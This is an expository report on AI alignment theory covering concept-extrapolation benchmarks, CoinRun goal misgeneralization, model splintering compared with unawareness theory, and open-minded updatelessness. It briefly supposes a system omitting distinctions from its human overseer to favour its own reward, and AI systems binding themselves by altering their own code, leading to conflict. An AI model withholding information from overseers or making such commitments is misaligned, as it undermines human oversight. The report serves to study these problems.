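Aligned AI's experiments replaced the undefined notion of naturalness with something a program could compute. Armstrong explained the idea to Filan with a simple task. Each training picture shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones, and the classifier has to say which. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a computer could use hundreds, since every stroke of every digit is enough to give the right answer. Further data reduce the hundreds to two, so no one has to define simplicity in advance. If the system later receives many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the upper digit and the lower digit are the features that now differ, and each is a candidate for what the labels meant. Pictures that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of the other would have produced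 different candidates.

### Happy faces

In 2022 Aligned AI turned this idea into a public test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The test uses pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the labels fit both recognising expressions and reading text. A second, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. Ideally, a human would then answer a single question about which one was wanted.

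The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which face and word conflict. The benchmark measures the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90 per cent accuracy, and the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. Aligned AI compared its own method, then unpublished, with DivDis, an earlier algorithm that works best when about half of the pictures conflict. The best results were an accuracy of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent and an average of 0.903. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm that reads only the word and uses it for both tasks can reach 0.75 by getting all of the text and half of the expressions right.

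A commenter objected that the benchmark tests clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups. A program could divide the pictures into four clusters, use the labels to identify two of them, and then construct both classifiers. Aligned AI replied that it intended the benchmark as a toy version of a tool that would monitor a deployed model and help its engineers when features splintered. This explains the benchmark's purpose but doesn't rebut the technical objection. The designers had also decided in advance that there were two features to find, and Armstrong acknowledged to Filan that this number was a human judgment about which features are important. When someone asked how to stop contestants from cropping the pictures to separate the word from the face, the reply was that this would be cheating, since it relies on knowing what the features are.

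### The coin at the end of the level

The company next tested an agent that acts, using CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still played well but headed for the end of the level and often skipped the coin. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so the reward didn't distinguish the two goals, and the agents had learned to go right.

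In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up with an agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The ACE agent began in the same kind of levels, then explored 50 new ones with the coin in random places, where it received no reward information. The algorithm compared the new observations with its training data and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin.

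The researchers then made two agents. The "prudent" one maximised the average of the two candidate rewards, the hedging Armstrong had proposed for splintered rewards. For the other, a human overseer could look at one picture typical of each candidate's high scores and say which candidate was right. After that one answer, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The baseline was a character that moved and jumped to the right at random.

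| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's small advantage probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. This is good evidence that ACE changed the agent's goal and did not just make it a better player.

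The results do not support the paper's subtitle, which speaks of "solving" goal misgeneralisation. Even with the human's answer, the agent missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not report the score of an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses come from a mistaken goal and how many from poor play. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also practised on levels with the coin moved. Because the algorithm is proprietary, the paper does not explain how the algorithm arrived at two candidates rather than twenty, the step that replaces the "natural" condition in the formalism.

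Generating the candidate rewards matters more than choosing among them. Armstrong told Filan that asking a human is only a stopgap for current systems, and that most of the problem is solved once the right extrapolation is among the candidates. In CoinRun, "go right" is the simpler reward, which is why standard agents learn it, so an agent that kept only the most natural refactoring would have kept the wrong one. The 50 levels with the coin in a new place revealed the alternative. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that there was good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped to reach "zero shot" learning, in which the system would need none.

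The need for examples limits what the result can show about changes of concept. In CoinRun the coin was on the screen throughout training, and the new levels only separated it from the right-hand wall. The system already had the features it needed to represent both goals. De Blanc's temperature controller lacks the features it needs when its designers replace its model of atoms with a quantum model that has none. The CoinRun result also doesn't show how the method would work with the general-purpose agents that companies deploy in 2026. Those agents get their goals from ordinary language and a wide variety of training tasks, and an overseer could rarely separate the possible meanings with two pictures.

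## Model splintering restated in the terms of unawareness theory

Armstrong proposed model splintering in 2020, ten years after Karni and Vierø's first paper on reverse Bayesianism, and seems to have arrived at the formalism independently. The proposal discusses AIXI, quantilizers and methods for learning rewards from people, and its technical companion suggests using Karl Popper's axioms for conditional probability. Neither appears to cite any work on unawareness. The 2023 primer by Franklin and colleagues cites ten works, on subjects such as wireheading and shifts in data, but none from unawareness theory.

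None of these works compares the two systems. The correspondences between the systems, and the worked examples based on them, are this report's interpretation of the published definitions.

### The state spaces of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper

An ordinary state space cannot represent unawareness, because the agent has an attitude to every set of states in it. In 2006 Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper solved this by using several state spaces at once. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper 2011) explains the construction and connects it to choice.

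Some of the spaces can express more than others. A projection maps each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer space cannot express. Suppose the poorer space describes only whether the tenant's rent rises, and the richer one also describes whether interest rates rise. The projection then maps two of the richer space's four states to "the rent rises" and the other two to "the rent does not rise". Every state of the poorer space has at least one richer state that projects to it. Erasing two facts one after the other must also give the same result as erasing both at once.

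An event is a set of states in one space together with all the richer states that project into that set. "The rent rises" therefore includes richer states where interest rates are high and others where they are low. The negation of an event contains only states in which the event can be expressed and is false. In the poorer space, neither "interest rates rise" nor its negation holds in any state.

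In the model, an unaware person is in a state of a rich space but considers only states of a poorer space possible. Such a person does not know whether interest rates will rise, and does not know that she doesn't know. An uncertain person also does not know whether rates will rise, but she knows that she doesn't know.

Schipper shows how an agent's choices could reveal whether she is unaware of an event or certain that it won't happen. An event is null for an agent if she does not care what her options would pay if it happened. An agent who is certain that interest rates won't rise treats a rise as null, but she still cares what her options pay if rates don't rise. An agent is unaware of an event when she treats both the event and its negation as null.

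### The map between models

Armstrong's terms translate as follows.

| Model splintering | Unawareness theory |
|---|---|
| Features | The vocabulary of a state space |
| Environments | States |
| The map q from new environments to old ones | The projection from a richer space to a poorer one |
| Several new environments that q sends to one old one | Refinement |
| New environments to which q does not apply | Expansion |
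| Q, the model's predictions | The agent's probabilities (a loose match) |
| Refactoring a reward | Keeping preferences over known outcomes fixed (a loose match) |

Like a projection, the map q goes from the richer description to the poorer one and reaches every old state. In the gas example, q leaves out a fact that the ideal gas law cannot express.

However, a projection applies to every state of the richer space, whereas q applies only to E*₀, the part of the new model that corresponds to something in the old one. Suppose the tenant has thought only about the rent and then realises that the landlord may sell. In Armstrong's formalism, the sale lies outside E*₀. A projection would have to map the sale to either "the rent rises" or "the rent does not rise", neither of which is right.

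In the paper on repeated sampling, Schipper avoids this problem by giving every space an extra state for novelty. For someone who has drawn only a red ball, the space has two states, "red" and "something new". When they draw a blue ball, the projection from the new space to the old one maps "blue" to "something new". The extra state is a catch-all, so every expansion becomes a refinement, as in de Canson's account. Armstrong could extend q to all new environments in the same way, but the designers would then have to give "something new" a probability and a reward before they knew what it contained.

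This difference determines when a reward can splinter. A refactoring R* must agree with the old reward wherever q applies, so if q applies everywhere, there is only one exact refactoring. Exact refactorings can therefore disagree only about an expansion, though Armstrong does not draw this conclusion. A pure refinement can splinter a reward only when the single exact refactoring has no simple definition in terms of the new features and so does not count as natural.

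### When the better model changes the odds

The two theories differ most in what they require of probabilities. Armstrong requires only that Q*₀, the new model's predictions about old events, be at least as good as Q, while reverse Bayesianism requires that Q*₀ equal Q.

To see this, take two mutually exclusive old events A and B with positive probability. In the new model their probabilities are Q*(q⁻¹(A)) and Q*(q⁻¹(B)), and reverse Bayesianism requires their ratio to remain Q(A)/Q(B). The probability of A given that either A or B happens depends only on that ratio, so Q*₀(A | A or B) = Q(A | A or B). Any conditional probability between old events reduces to a comparison of this kind. Conversely, if all these conditional probabilities stay the same, so do the ratios. Environments outside E*₀ make no difference, since q⁻¹ never includes them.

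Armstrong's definition always permits reverse Bayesianism, because predictions equal to the old ones are at least as good. It also permits any departure from reverse Bayesianism that improves the model. Suppose a robot watches objects on a conveyor belt and expects two red ones for every three blue ones. In one case it then learns to tell matte objects from glossy ones, and in another it learns to tell day from night.

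| Model | Red | Blue | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2:3 |
| New model with gloss | 0.1 matte + 0.3 glossy | 0.2 matte + 0.4 glossy | 2:3 |
| New model with time of day | 0.2 day + 0.3 night | 0.3 day + 0.2 night | 1:1 |

Gloss has nothing to do with how often red objects arrive, so the odds stay at 2:3 and Q*₀ = Q. The time of day does matter, because the robot had estimated the odds from a sample taken during the day, when blue objects are more common. It could not notice this bias until it could tell day from night. If half of all objects are red, the average squared error of its forecasts falls from 0.26 to 0.25. The second new model is therefore better by Armstrong's standard, but it violates reverse Bayesianism.

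Defenders of the rule would again separate drawing the distinction from learning that the sample was biased. Piermont's rule has these two stages and reduces to reverse Bayesianism when the second rules nothing out. None of the four new possibilities in the example has been ruled out, so Piermont's rule would keep the odds at 2:3 unless the robot also considered different ways its sample might have been taken. Armstrong's definition handles the case more easily because it does not separate the two stages, but this also means we cannot use it to work out how much of a change came from the new concept and how much from new data.

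Some of the transitions in Armstrong's technical companion do keep the old odds. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics leaves the mechanical predictions unchanged. Armstrong describes a stricter case in which the new feature is also independent of the old ones, such as adding a mild rotation to a model of planets that do not collide. This independence is close to Steele and Stefánsson's condition that a discovery be evidentially irrelevant. Another transition, replacing an angle with its sine in the law of refraction, counts as a model refinement because it improves Q, although nobody becomes aware of anything new.

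The two rules also differ in that reverse Bayesianism applies to a person's degrees of belief, while Q is a predictive model that nobody has to believe. An engineer can use the ideal gas law while knowing that it is false. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, calls Q the model's "beliefs" but warns about the word. It also points out that Q records only what a model predicts, so two sets of equations with the same predictions count as the same model.

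Q also does not have to cover every event. The ideal gas law, for instance, gives no probability for the pressure when only the volume is known. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the old model's odds, so it does not apply where the old model assigns none.

Reverse Bayesianism and Armstrong's standard have different purposes, which explains much of the difference in their strictness. An agent that has just thought of a new possibility may have no data about it, so it cannot check which model predicts better. Reverse Bayesianism is a rule for what to believe in the meantime. Armstrong's standard becomes useful once there is enough evidence to compare the models. A designer could accept both principles, keeping the old odds until the evidence favours others.

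### Measuring the change

Armstrong's category-theory version at first required the probabilities of two models to match exactly wherever the models correspond. For refinements, this is the conservative rule that the probabilities of an old possibility's parts must add up to its old probability. Exact matching treats two models as consistent views of one reality, but physicists adopted relativity because it agreed approximately with Newtonian mechanics at low energies and was more accurate where the two diverged. Armstrong therefore relaxed the requirement in *Generalised models*.

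Armstrong replaces exact matching with a number, L, which is the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make them match. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, suggests using L to measure how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. A low value can mean that the two models make similar predictions, or that the situations where they differ are unlikely.

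For refinements, L measures how far a transition departs from reverse Bayesianism. In the conveyor belt example, it is 0 for the model with gloss and 0.2 for the model with time of day, because the probability of each colour has moved by 0.1. For expansions, L does not measure this, because it can be the same whether or not the transition obeys reverse Bayesianism. If the tenant's probabilities go from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, with 0.2 for a sale, the change satisfies reverse Bayesianism but L is 0.4. L is always twice the probability of the new possibility when an expansion obeys reverse Bayesianism. If the tenant's probabilities go instead to 0.4 and 0.4, with 0.2 for a sale, the old odds change from 2:3 to 1:1, which violates reverse Bayesianism, but L is still 0.4.

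L also contains no information about rewards. A furred red cube with a probability of 0.001 adds only about 0.002 to L, but "count red" and "count smooth" differ completely on it. A system that used L to detect splintering would miss rare situations in which its goal was no longer well defined.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* raises the more basic problem that, when two models disagree fundamentally about part of the world, it becomes unclear what it means for a state of one to correspond to a state of the other. The critique concludes that nobody has yet identified the right class of transitions between models, and suggests replacing the yes-or-no correspondence with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models. This would bring the formalism closer to de Blanc's, in which a new state can correspond partly to one old state and partly to another.

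### Rewards and preferences over known outcomes

Karni and Vierø construct states from acts and consequences, so their theory covers both refinement and expansion. Discovering a new consequence expands the state space by adding states. Discovering a new act refines it by splitting each old state according to which consequence the act would have.

Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries that a known act can lead to a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not think the bowls could contribute to the fever. A discovery like this can splinter a reward without introducing a new concept. If two refactorings of the reward differ only in an environment with zero probability, the difference is harmless until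 the system learns that the environment can occur. Splintering is therefore a wider category than awareness growth.

Karni and Vierø use the axiom of invariant risk preferences to connect an agent's preferences before and after a discovery. Under this axiom, the agent ranks lotteries over the already known consequences the same way before and after the discovery. A lottery gives each of several consequences with a stated probability. In expected utility theory, this ranking determines the relative sizes of the utility differences between consequences, so the old utilities stay the same apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

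In one example from unawareness theory, Columbus can consider reaching India, turning back or losing ships, but not finding a new continent. When he becomes aware of that outcome, his preferences among gambles on the old outcomes stay the same, but the theory does not determine how good the new outcome is. Similarly, a refactoring determines the reward for old environments but not for environments outside E*₀.

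But Karni and Vierø attach utility to consequences, which they assume keep their identity as awareness grows, whereas Armstrong attaches reward to features, which may only have been correlated with what the designers wanted. Suppose Columbus's backers valued a landfall in the west because their maps showed it would mean trade with Asia. Once they learn of a continent in between, a landfall and trade with Asia are separate consequences. Under invariant risk preferences, the backers value the old consequence as before, but this doesn't determine which of the two it was. Schipper comes near this problem in the sampling paper, where he accepts that an agent may reasonably violate reverse Bayesianism when a discovery also overturns her interpretation of events she already knew about. His sampling model avoids such cases because the agent's beliefs concern only whether something new occurs, not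 what it is like.

Refactoring is also stricter about refinements than reverse Bayesianism. When an old possibility splits, reverse Bayesianism fixes the total probability of the parts and lets the agent decide how to divide it. Refactoring gives each part the full old reward. Suppose designers assign 10 points to a room full of gas at the right temperature, without distinguishing between gases. Nine in ten such rooms contain air, which the designers would value at 12 points, and one in ten contains chlorine, which they would value at −8, so the average is 10. When the system learns to tell the gases apart, the only exact refactoring still gives 10 points to both.

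A rule closer to reverse Bayesianism would let the parts have different rewards, as long as their average, weighted by the new model's probabilities, stayed at 10. Armstrong does not consider this rule. It would let designers correct the reward for chlorine, but many sets of rewards have the same average, so designers would have to choose among them for refinements, as they do for expansions.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above" for outcomes that nobody has yet conceived of, and gives it a utility. In one example, a patient chooses between two medications that can each succeed, fail or have an unforeseen long-term effect. This gives nine states, only four of which the patient can fully describe. Because every bet must be possible to settle once the uncertainty is resolved, an act may yield "none of the above" only in states where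 such a consequence would be discovered. The utility of "none of the above" represents the patient's fear or excitement about discovery.

An AI designer could use the same device to make a system cautious, by setting a low reward for anything outside the old model. This would resemble Armstrong's penalty for environments unlike the training data and would have a similar weakness, because the system would assign the same reward to an odd-coloured cube as to a world in which robots have replaced people.

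### What each theory could take from the other

Alignment researchers could borrow the economists' way of stating conditions in terms of choices. Armstrong's equation compares two reward functions, but engineers often cannot read a trained system's reward function directly. A choice-based version would require a system to rank gambles over old environments the same way before and after its model changes. Engineers could test this by offering the sorting robot gambles on ordinary rubes and bleggs. The test needs gambles because choices between guaranteed outcomes show which outcome the robot prefers but not by how much. A system could pass the test and still treat every unfamiliar object badly. The axioms behind the test are also open to the counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism.

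Unawareness structures would also model the human supervisor more accurately. The supervisor who labels rubes attends only to colour. A system that models the supervisor as uncertain about whether shape matters will treat the answer to a question about shape as a preference the supervisor already had. But if the supervisor is unaware of shape, the question introduces the distinction, and the supervisor may form a preference only on hearing it.

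Whoever is asking can then choose which distinctions to mention to suit their own interests. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who has not thought of some of the costs a contractor might have. The contractor can mention these costs before the buyer offers a set of contracts. If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs mentions them, since otherwise none of the contracts would be acceptable. If the buyer has overlooked only low costs, no contractor mentions them. The buyer also learns from what the contractor chooses to mention, so Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the costs that the buyer cannot rule out on that basis. Armstrong's proposal that a system should ask a human when its reward splinters assumes that the system will mention the distinctions that matter,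 but a system that scores well under one refactoring might have an incentive to leave them out.

Economists could take up Armstrong's problem that a feature may have several natural extensions. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's model has exactly one projection between any two comparable spaces, and the theorist supplies it. Armstrong says that a feature splinters when there is no single natural way to extend q to all the new environments. This matters for beliefs as well as for rewards. Suppose an agent knows only rubes and bleggs, at odds of 2:3, and then learns that colour and shape can vary separately. Its new model gives 0.3 to red cubes, 0.2 to red eggs, 0.1 to blue cubes and 0.4 to blue eggs. If "rube" meant a red object and "blegg" a blue one, the odds are now 1:1 and the agent has violated reverse Bayesianism. If they meant a cube and an egg, the odds are still 2:3 and the agent has obeyed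 it. The agent has to decide what its old concepts refer to before it can use reverse Bayesianism to judge how likely a rube is.

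## Open-minded updatelessness: commitments made before all the possibilities are known

Armstrong developed model splintering without using unawareness theory, but *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) applies the theory to a problem about commitments. An agent commits itself to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different plan. Its goal stays the same, but it has to decide whether to keep the commitment.

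### Acting on the prior

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from 2009, shows why an agent might want to stick to a plan even after learning that doing so will lose it money. Omega, a perfect predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks you for $10. After tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs you $10 and brings you nothing. But before the toss, being someone who would pay had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45.

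An updateless agent pays. It follows the policy that looked best from its prior, the probabilities it started with, even after learning which situation it is in. Wei Dai proposed the first updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A policy σ specifies an action for every observation the agent might make, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o),

where p(σ → o) is the prior probability of outcome o if the agent follows σ, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome. An "updateful" agent conditionalises on what it has seen and then chooses the best action from there, so it keeps its $10.

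The formula needs a complete list of observations and outcomes. If an agent discovers an outcome missing from the list, it learns that the policy it is following was best only relative to an incomplete list.

### The commitment race

An agent could avoid this problem by thinking for a long time before it commits. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why it might not wait. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. Agents who choose purely by expected consequences give in to any commitment they learn about, so each of them has a reason to commit first. "First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time, because an agent that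 can predict another's decision may respond to a commitment the other has not yet made.

Becoming updateless is like making a large number of commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it early, while they still know little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two formulas for dividing a gain can give different answers. Many years later the systems meet, and the difference leads to all-out war.

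Kokotajlo does not present this as the default outcome, and the argument depends on reasoning about idealised agents. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly by altering its own code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on after first hearing about the idea, and was later glad that people cannot really commit themselves in that way.

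Macé and colleagues add that an agent in a hurry may be unaware of possibilities that matter. For instance, it might have no conception of what its counterpart considers fair. They ask how an agent can be updateless without being limited to what it had thought of before it committed.

### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues study a version of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first. Alice sees the move and then makes her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. (If both swerve, she gets something between 0 and −1.)

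Only two of Alice's policies matter here. She can stand firm, daring whatever the predictor does, or give way, daring only if the predictor has swerved. If the predictor foresees that she will stand firm, it swerves and she gets 0, but if it foresees that she will give way, it dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice therefore stands firm. An updateful Alice always gives way, because once the predictor has dared, she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring.

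Now suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever they foresee. They need not be irrational. They may have unusual preferences, or may have committed themselves to daring because they think it fair. If p is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, then

U(stand firm) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p

U(give way) = −1.

Alice should swerve if p, the probability that the predictor is crazy, is more than 0.1. If p is 0.05, she loses only 0.5 on average by daring, so her policy is to dare. If the predictor then dares too, she can be sure it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. She still dares, and crashes. An updateless agent accepts this outcome because the same policy makes normal predictors swerve.

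So far Alice has had crazy predictors in mind from the start. Macé and colleagues next suppose that the possibility has never occurred to her. She is certain that standing firm will bring her 0, and commits to standing firm. Then the predictor dares. Her model of the game can't explain this, and she thinks of crazy predictors for the first time. (She might have thought of something else, such as that she had misread the predictor's move.) Suppose she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of 0.2.

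### Keeping the plan or revising it

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. A closed-minded Alice stands firm, although by her new prior standing firm is worth −2 on average and giving way is worth −1. Closed-mindedness is also sometimes undefined. If the agent discovers a rule that forbids the action it had planned, it can no longer follow the plan and needs a fallback, such as the closest plan that the rule allows.

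An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the outset, judging by what it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best according to that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Macé and colleagues call this ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. An open-minded Alice with a prior of 0.2 swerves.

Alice gives crazy predictors the probability they should have had before anyone moved, rather than conditionalising on the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. She still cares about how she would have fared against a normal predictor. With a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.2, she would have dared and crashed, as a closed-minded agent would. Open-mindedness changes the prior from which an agent judges its policy, but the agent is still updateless about everything it observes.

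### Exploitation

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. It foresees that if it dares, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares in order to give her the idea. If she had been certain to stand firm, it would have swerved.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some type of opponent does best by increasing the agent's awareness and if the agent's revised policy then does worse against that type than its original policy would have. Alice is exploitable because she gets −1 by swerving against a normal predictor, and would have got 0 by standing firm.

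They therefore define a third agent, which is open-minded except when revising its policy would make it exploitable. In those cases it accepts only policies it found acceptable before the discovery. The results for a prior of 0.2 are as follows.

| Alice after the discovery | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded, dares | 0 | −10 | −2 |
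| Ex-ante optimal, swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable, dares | 0 | −10 | −2 |

No version of Alice can be both optimal and unexploitable here, because swerving is the only optimal response to the discovery and daring is the only response that a normal predictor cannot exploit. The same conflict can arise whenever an opponent can cause a discovery that changes the agent's mind in the opponent's favour, if that change is good for the agent on average but bad against that opponent.

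The unexploitable agent behaves like the closed-minded one in this game but not in others. Suppose a passer-by tells Alice about crazy predictors before the game begins. Since she already has the idea, no predictor gains by giving it to her. The unexploitable Alice is therefore free to revise her policy and gives way, while a closed-minded Alice would still stand firm.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version and think that the unexploitable one gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. The numbers support this preference, because the average of −2 for daring already includes the benefit of making normal predictors swerve, which is too small to make up for the crashes. The passer-by case also shows that what they call exploitation does not leave Alice worse off. If she had known about crazy predictors all along and given them a probability of 0.2, she would have given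 way, normal predictors would have dared, and she would have got the same −1. An agent that stands firm only because an opponent gave it the idea is responding to the source of the idea instead of to how common crazy predictors are.

This defence assumes that Alice's new prior is a good one. Suppose one predictor in twenty is crazy, but Alice divides her probability evenly between the types she knows of. After the discovery she gives crazy predictors 0.5, calculates that standing firm is worth −5, and gives way. Normal predictors foresee this and dare, so she gets −1 every time. Standing firm would have given her −0.5 on average. An opponent who can make Alice overestimate the probability of a new possibility can therefore harm her.

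Kokotajlo made a similar objection when the proposal appeared. If agents revise their priors whenever they become aware of a new strategy, they can influence each other by committing to outrageous strategies nobody had considered. Once the others learn of such a strategy, they will decide they should have allowed for it from the beginning, and will give in. Agents would then race to make these commitments, which is the problem open-mindedness was meant to ease. The proposal's defenders replied that opponents only have an incentive to tell an open-minded agent things it would have wanted to know at the start. That answers the objection unless seeing one crazy opponent makes the agent assign a higher prior to crazy opponents, in which case the race continues.

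### The missing rule for priors

Macé and colleagues treat the new prior as an input to their model and do not offer a rule for setting it. They mention spreading probability evenly, which they call unrealistic, and giving more to simple hypotheses. They find it somewhat more realistic for Alice to consider how her counterparts came to reason as they do. An evolutionary process, for example, might have given some of them a preference for crashing. They would like an agent to have principles for assigning a prior to any list of possibilities, and to reapply those principles whenever the list grows. The principles might also change as the agent reflects.

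Reverse Bayesianism can't provide the missing probability, because the rule never determines the probability of a new possibility. It only preserves the ratios between old probabilities, and Alice had only one type of predictor in mind, so there are no ratios to preserve. Her best choice in the game depends on whether the missing probability is above or below 0.1. Macé and colleagues mention the rule in an appendix and accept the criticism of it by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson.

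Even if Alice gives some probability to a catch-all, "something I have not thought of", she still has to decide, when she finds out what it contained, whether to judge her policy by her old prior or by a new one. A critic of the proposal argued that a careful Alice would have included a catch-all and committed herself less firmly. One of the proposal's defenders agreed that she should, and that this could prevent some bad commitments.

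Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent can reconstruct a prior at all, since this requires separating the evidence it has observed from the conclusions it has reached by thinking. Alice thought of crazy predictors only because one dared. She now has to estimate how probable she should have found them before she saw anything, even though she knows that one dared. Scientists who add hypotheses during an inquiry have the same difficulty. Sterkenburg and de Heide deal with it by giving a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data already observed. An open-minded Alice likewise gives "crazy" no credit for explaining the predictor's move, but the move can still influence the prior she picks.

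### What Macé and colleagues borrowed and changed

The proposal draws on research into unawareness. Its name comes from Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism. The formal treatment of Alice's game uses generalized extensive-form games, which Heifetz, Meier and Schipper published in 2013. Schipper also commented on a draft of the proposal.

An ordinary extensive-form game is a tree of possible moves. A generalized one contains several trees, some of which leave out moves or types that others include, and a player's position in the game includes which trees she has in mind. Alice begins with a small tree that contains only the normal predictor, and she has a plan for the position "the predictor has dared" in that tree. After the discovery, she is at a different position in a larger tree that contains both types. Her original plan didn't cover this position because she couldn't conceive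 of it. To remain closed-minded, she has to treat the new position as if it were the old one.

Reverse Bayesianism and its rivals address what an agent should believe just after a discovery, given what it believed just before. Macé and colleagues borrowed this theory but changed the question. Their open-minded updateless agent asks what it should have believed at the outset, before it had any of its present evidence. Pettigrew had noted that a discovery often gives people a reason to stop relying on their earlier beliefs. The open-minded agent does not need to rely on them, because it replaces its whole prior, but its old probabilities then no longer constrain the new ones. Philosophers had considered a similar approach to planning. Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010 that agents should follow the plan that is best by their initial beliefs, but he did not discuss awareness growth.

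The definitions in *Open-minded updatelessness* are informal. Macé and colleagues write that the theory of generalized games could make them fully rigorous, but they work through only the one example. The example shows that optimality and unexploitability can conflict, but not how often. They also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well as their beliefs, and mention ontological crises as a related problem. Revising a prior changes only an agent's beliefs, and de Blanc's agent had already solved that half of the problem.

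### Lizard worlds

A year later Abram Demski, who had worked on updateless decision theory for some time, took up the idea in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He did so because he worried that a prior contains too much, whereas Macé and colleagues were concerned that it might leave something out.

The essay's main example is Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any visitor whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else. Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to ending up there and 0.95 to ending up on Earth, where it will face Nesov's mugging. The policy of paying Omega is worth $45 on Earth, or $42.75 when weighted by 0.95. If the lizards offer $1,000 for refusing to pay, the policy of refusing is worth $50 when weighted by 0.05. So the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega. It still refuses after a lifetime of evidence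 that it lives on Earth, because evidence never changes the prior it uses.

The example matters because agents need broad priors to learn. An agent that begins with few possibilities may be missing the true one, but adding very many more will bring in some strange ones. People who discuss UDT usually assume that the agent's prior matches the problem description, but a real agent would have to learn what problem it faces. Demski concludes that the standard results about UDT depend on learning, which UDT does not guarantee.

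Demski discusses a remedy in which the agent updates slowly. Let P₀ be the original prior, and Pₙ the beliefs the agent would have after conditionalising on everything it saw up to time n. At time t the agent follows UDT using P_f(t) instead of P₀, where f(t) grows without limit but can lag far behind t. If f(t) is the square root of t, for example, the agent on day 100 acts on its beliefs from day 10. It is updateless about recent events, so it can still pay Omega just after a coin toss, but it eventually accepts every particular fact. Demski calls this condition Eventual Learning, and uses it to illustrate what UDT lacks without endorsing it as a norm.

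In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week to ask for $100, always based on the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid. Standard UDT pays forever because the calculation is the same every week, but an agent that satisfies the condition would eventually stop. Demski suspects that many readers will begin to have doubts as the weeks go by. For those who would still happily pay, Demski offers a version in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

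Demski also considers treating the two results of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, the agent has $500, and a fair bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth under the two results. Paying twice leaves $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives $200 × $30,500, or 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero. So the agent should pay twice. Demski admits this is only a sketch. In a single mugging, the side that benefits has nothing to offer the side that pays, so the bargain would have to be part of a larger one.

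### Which prior to endorse

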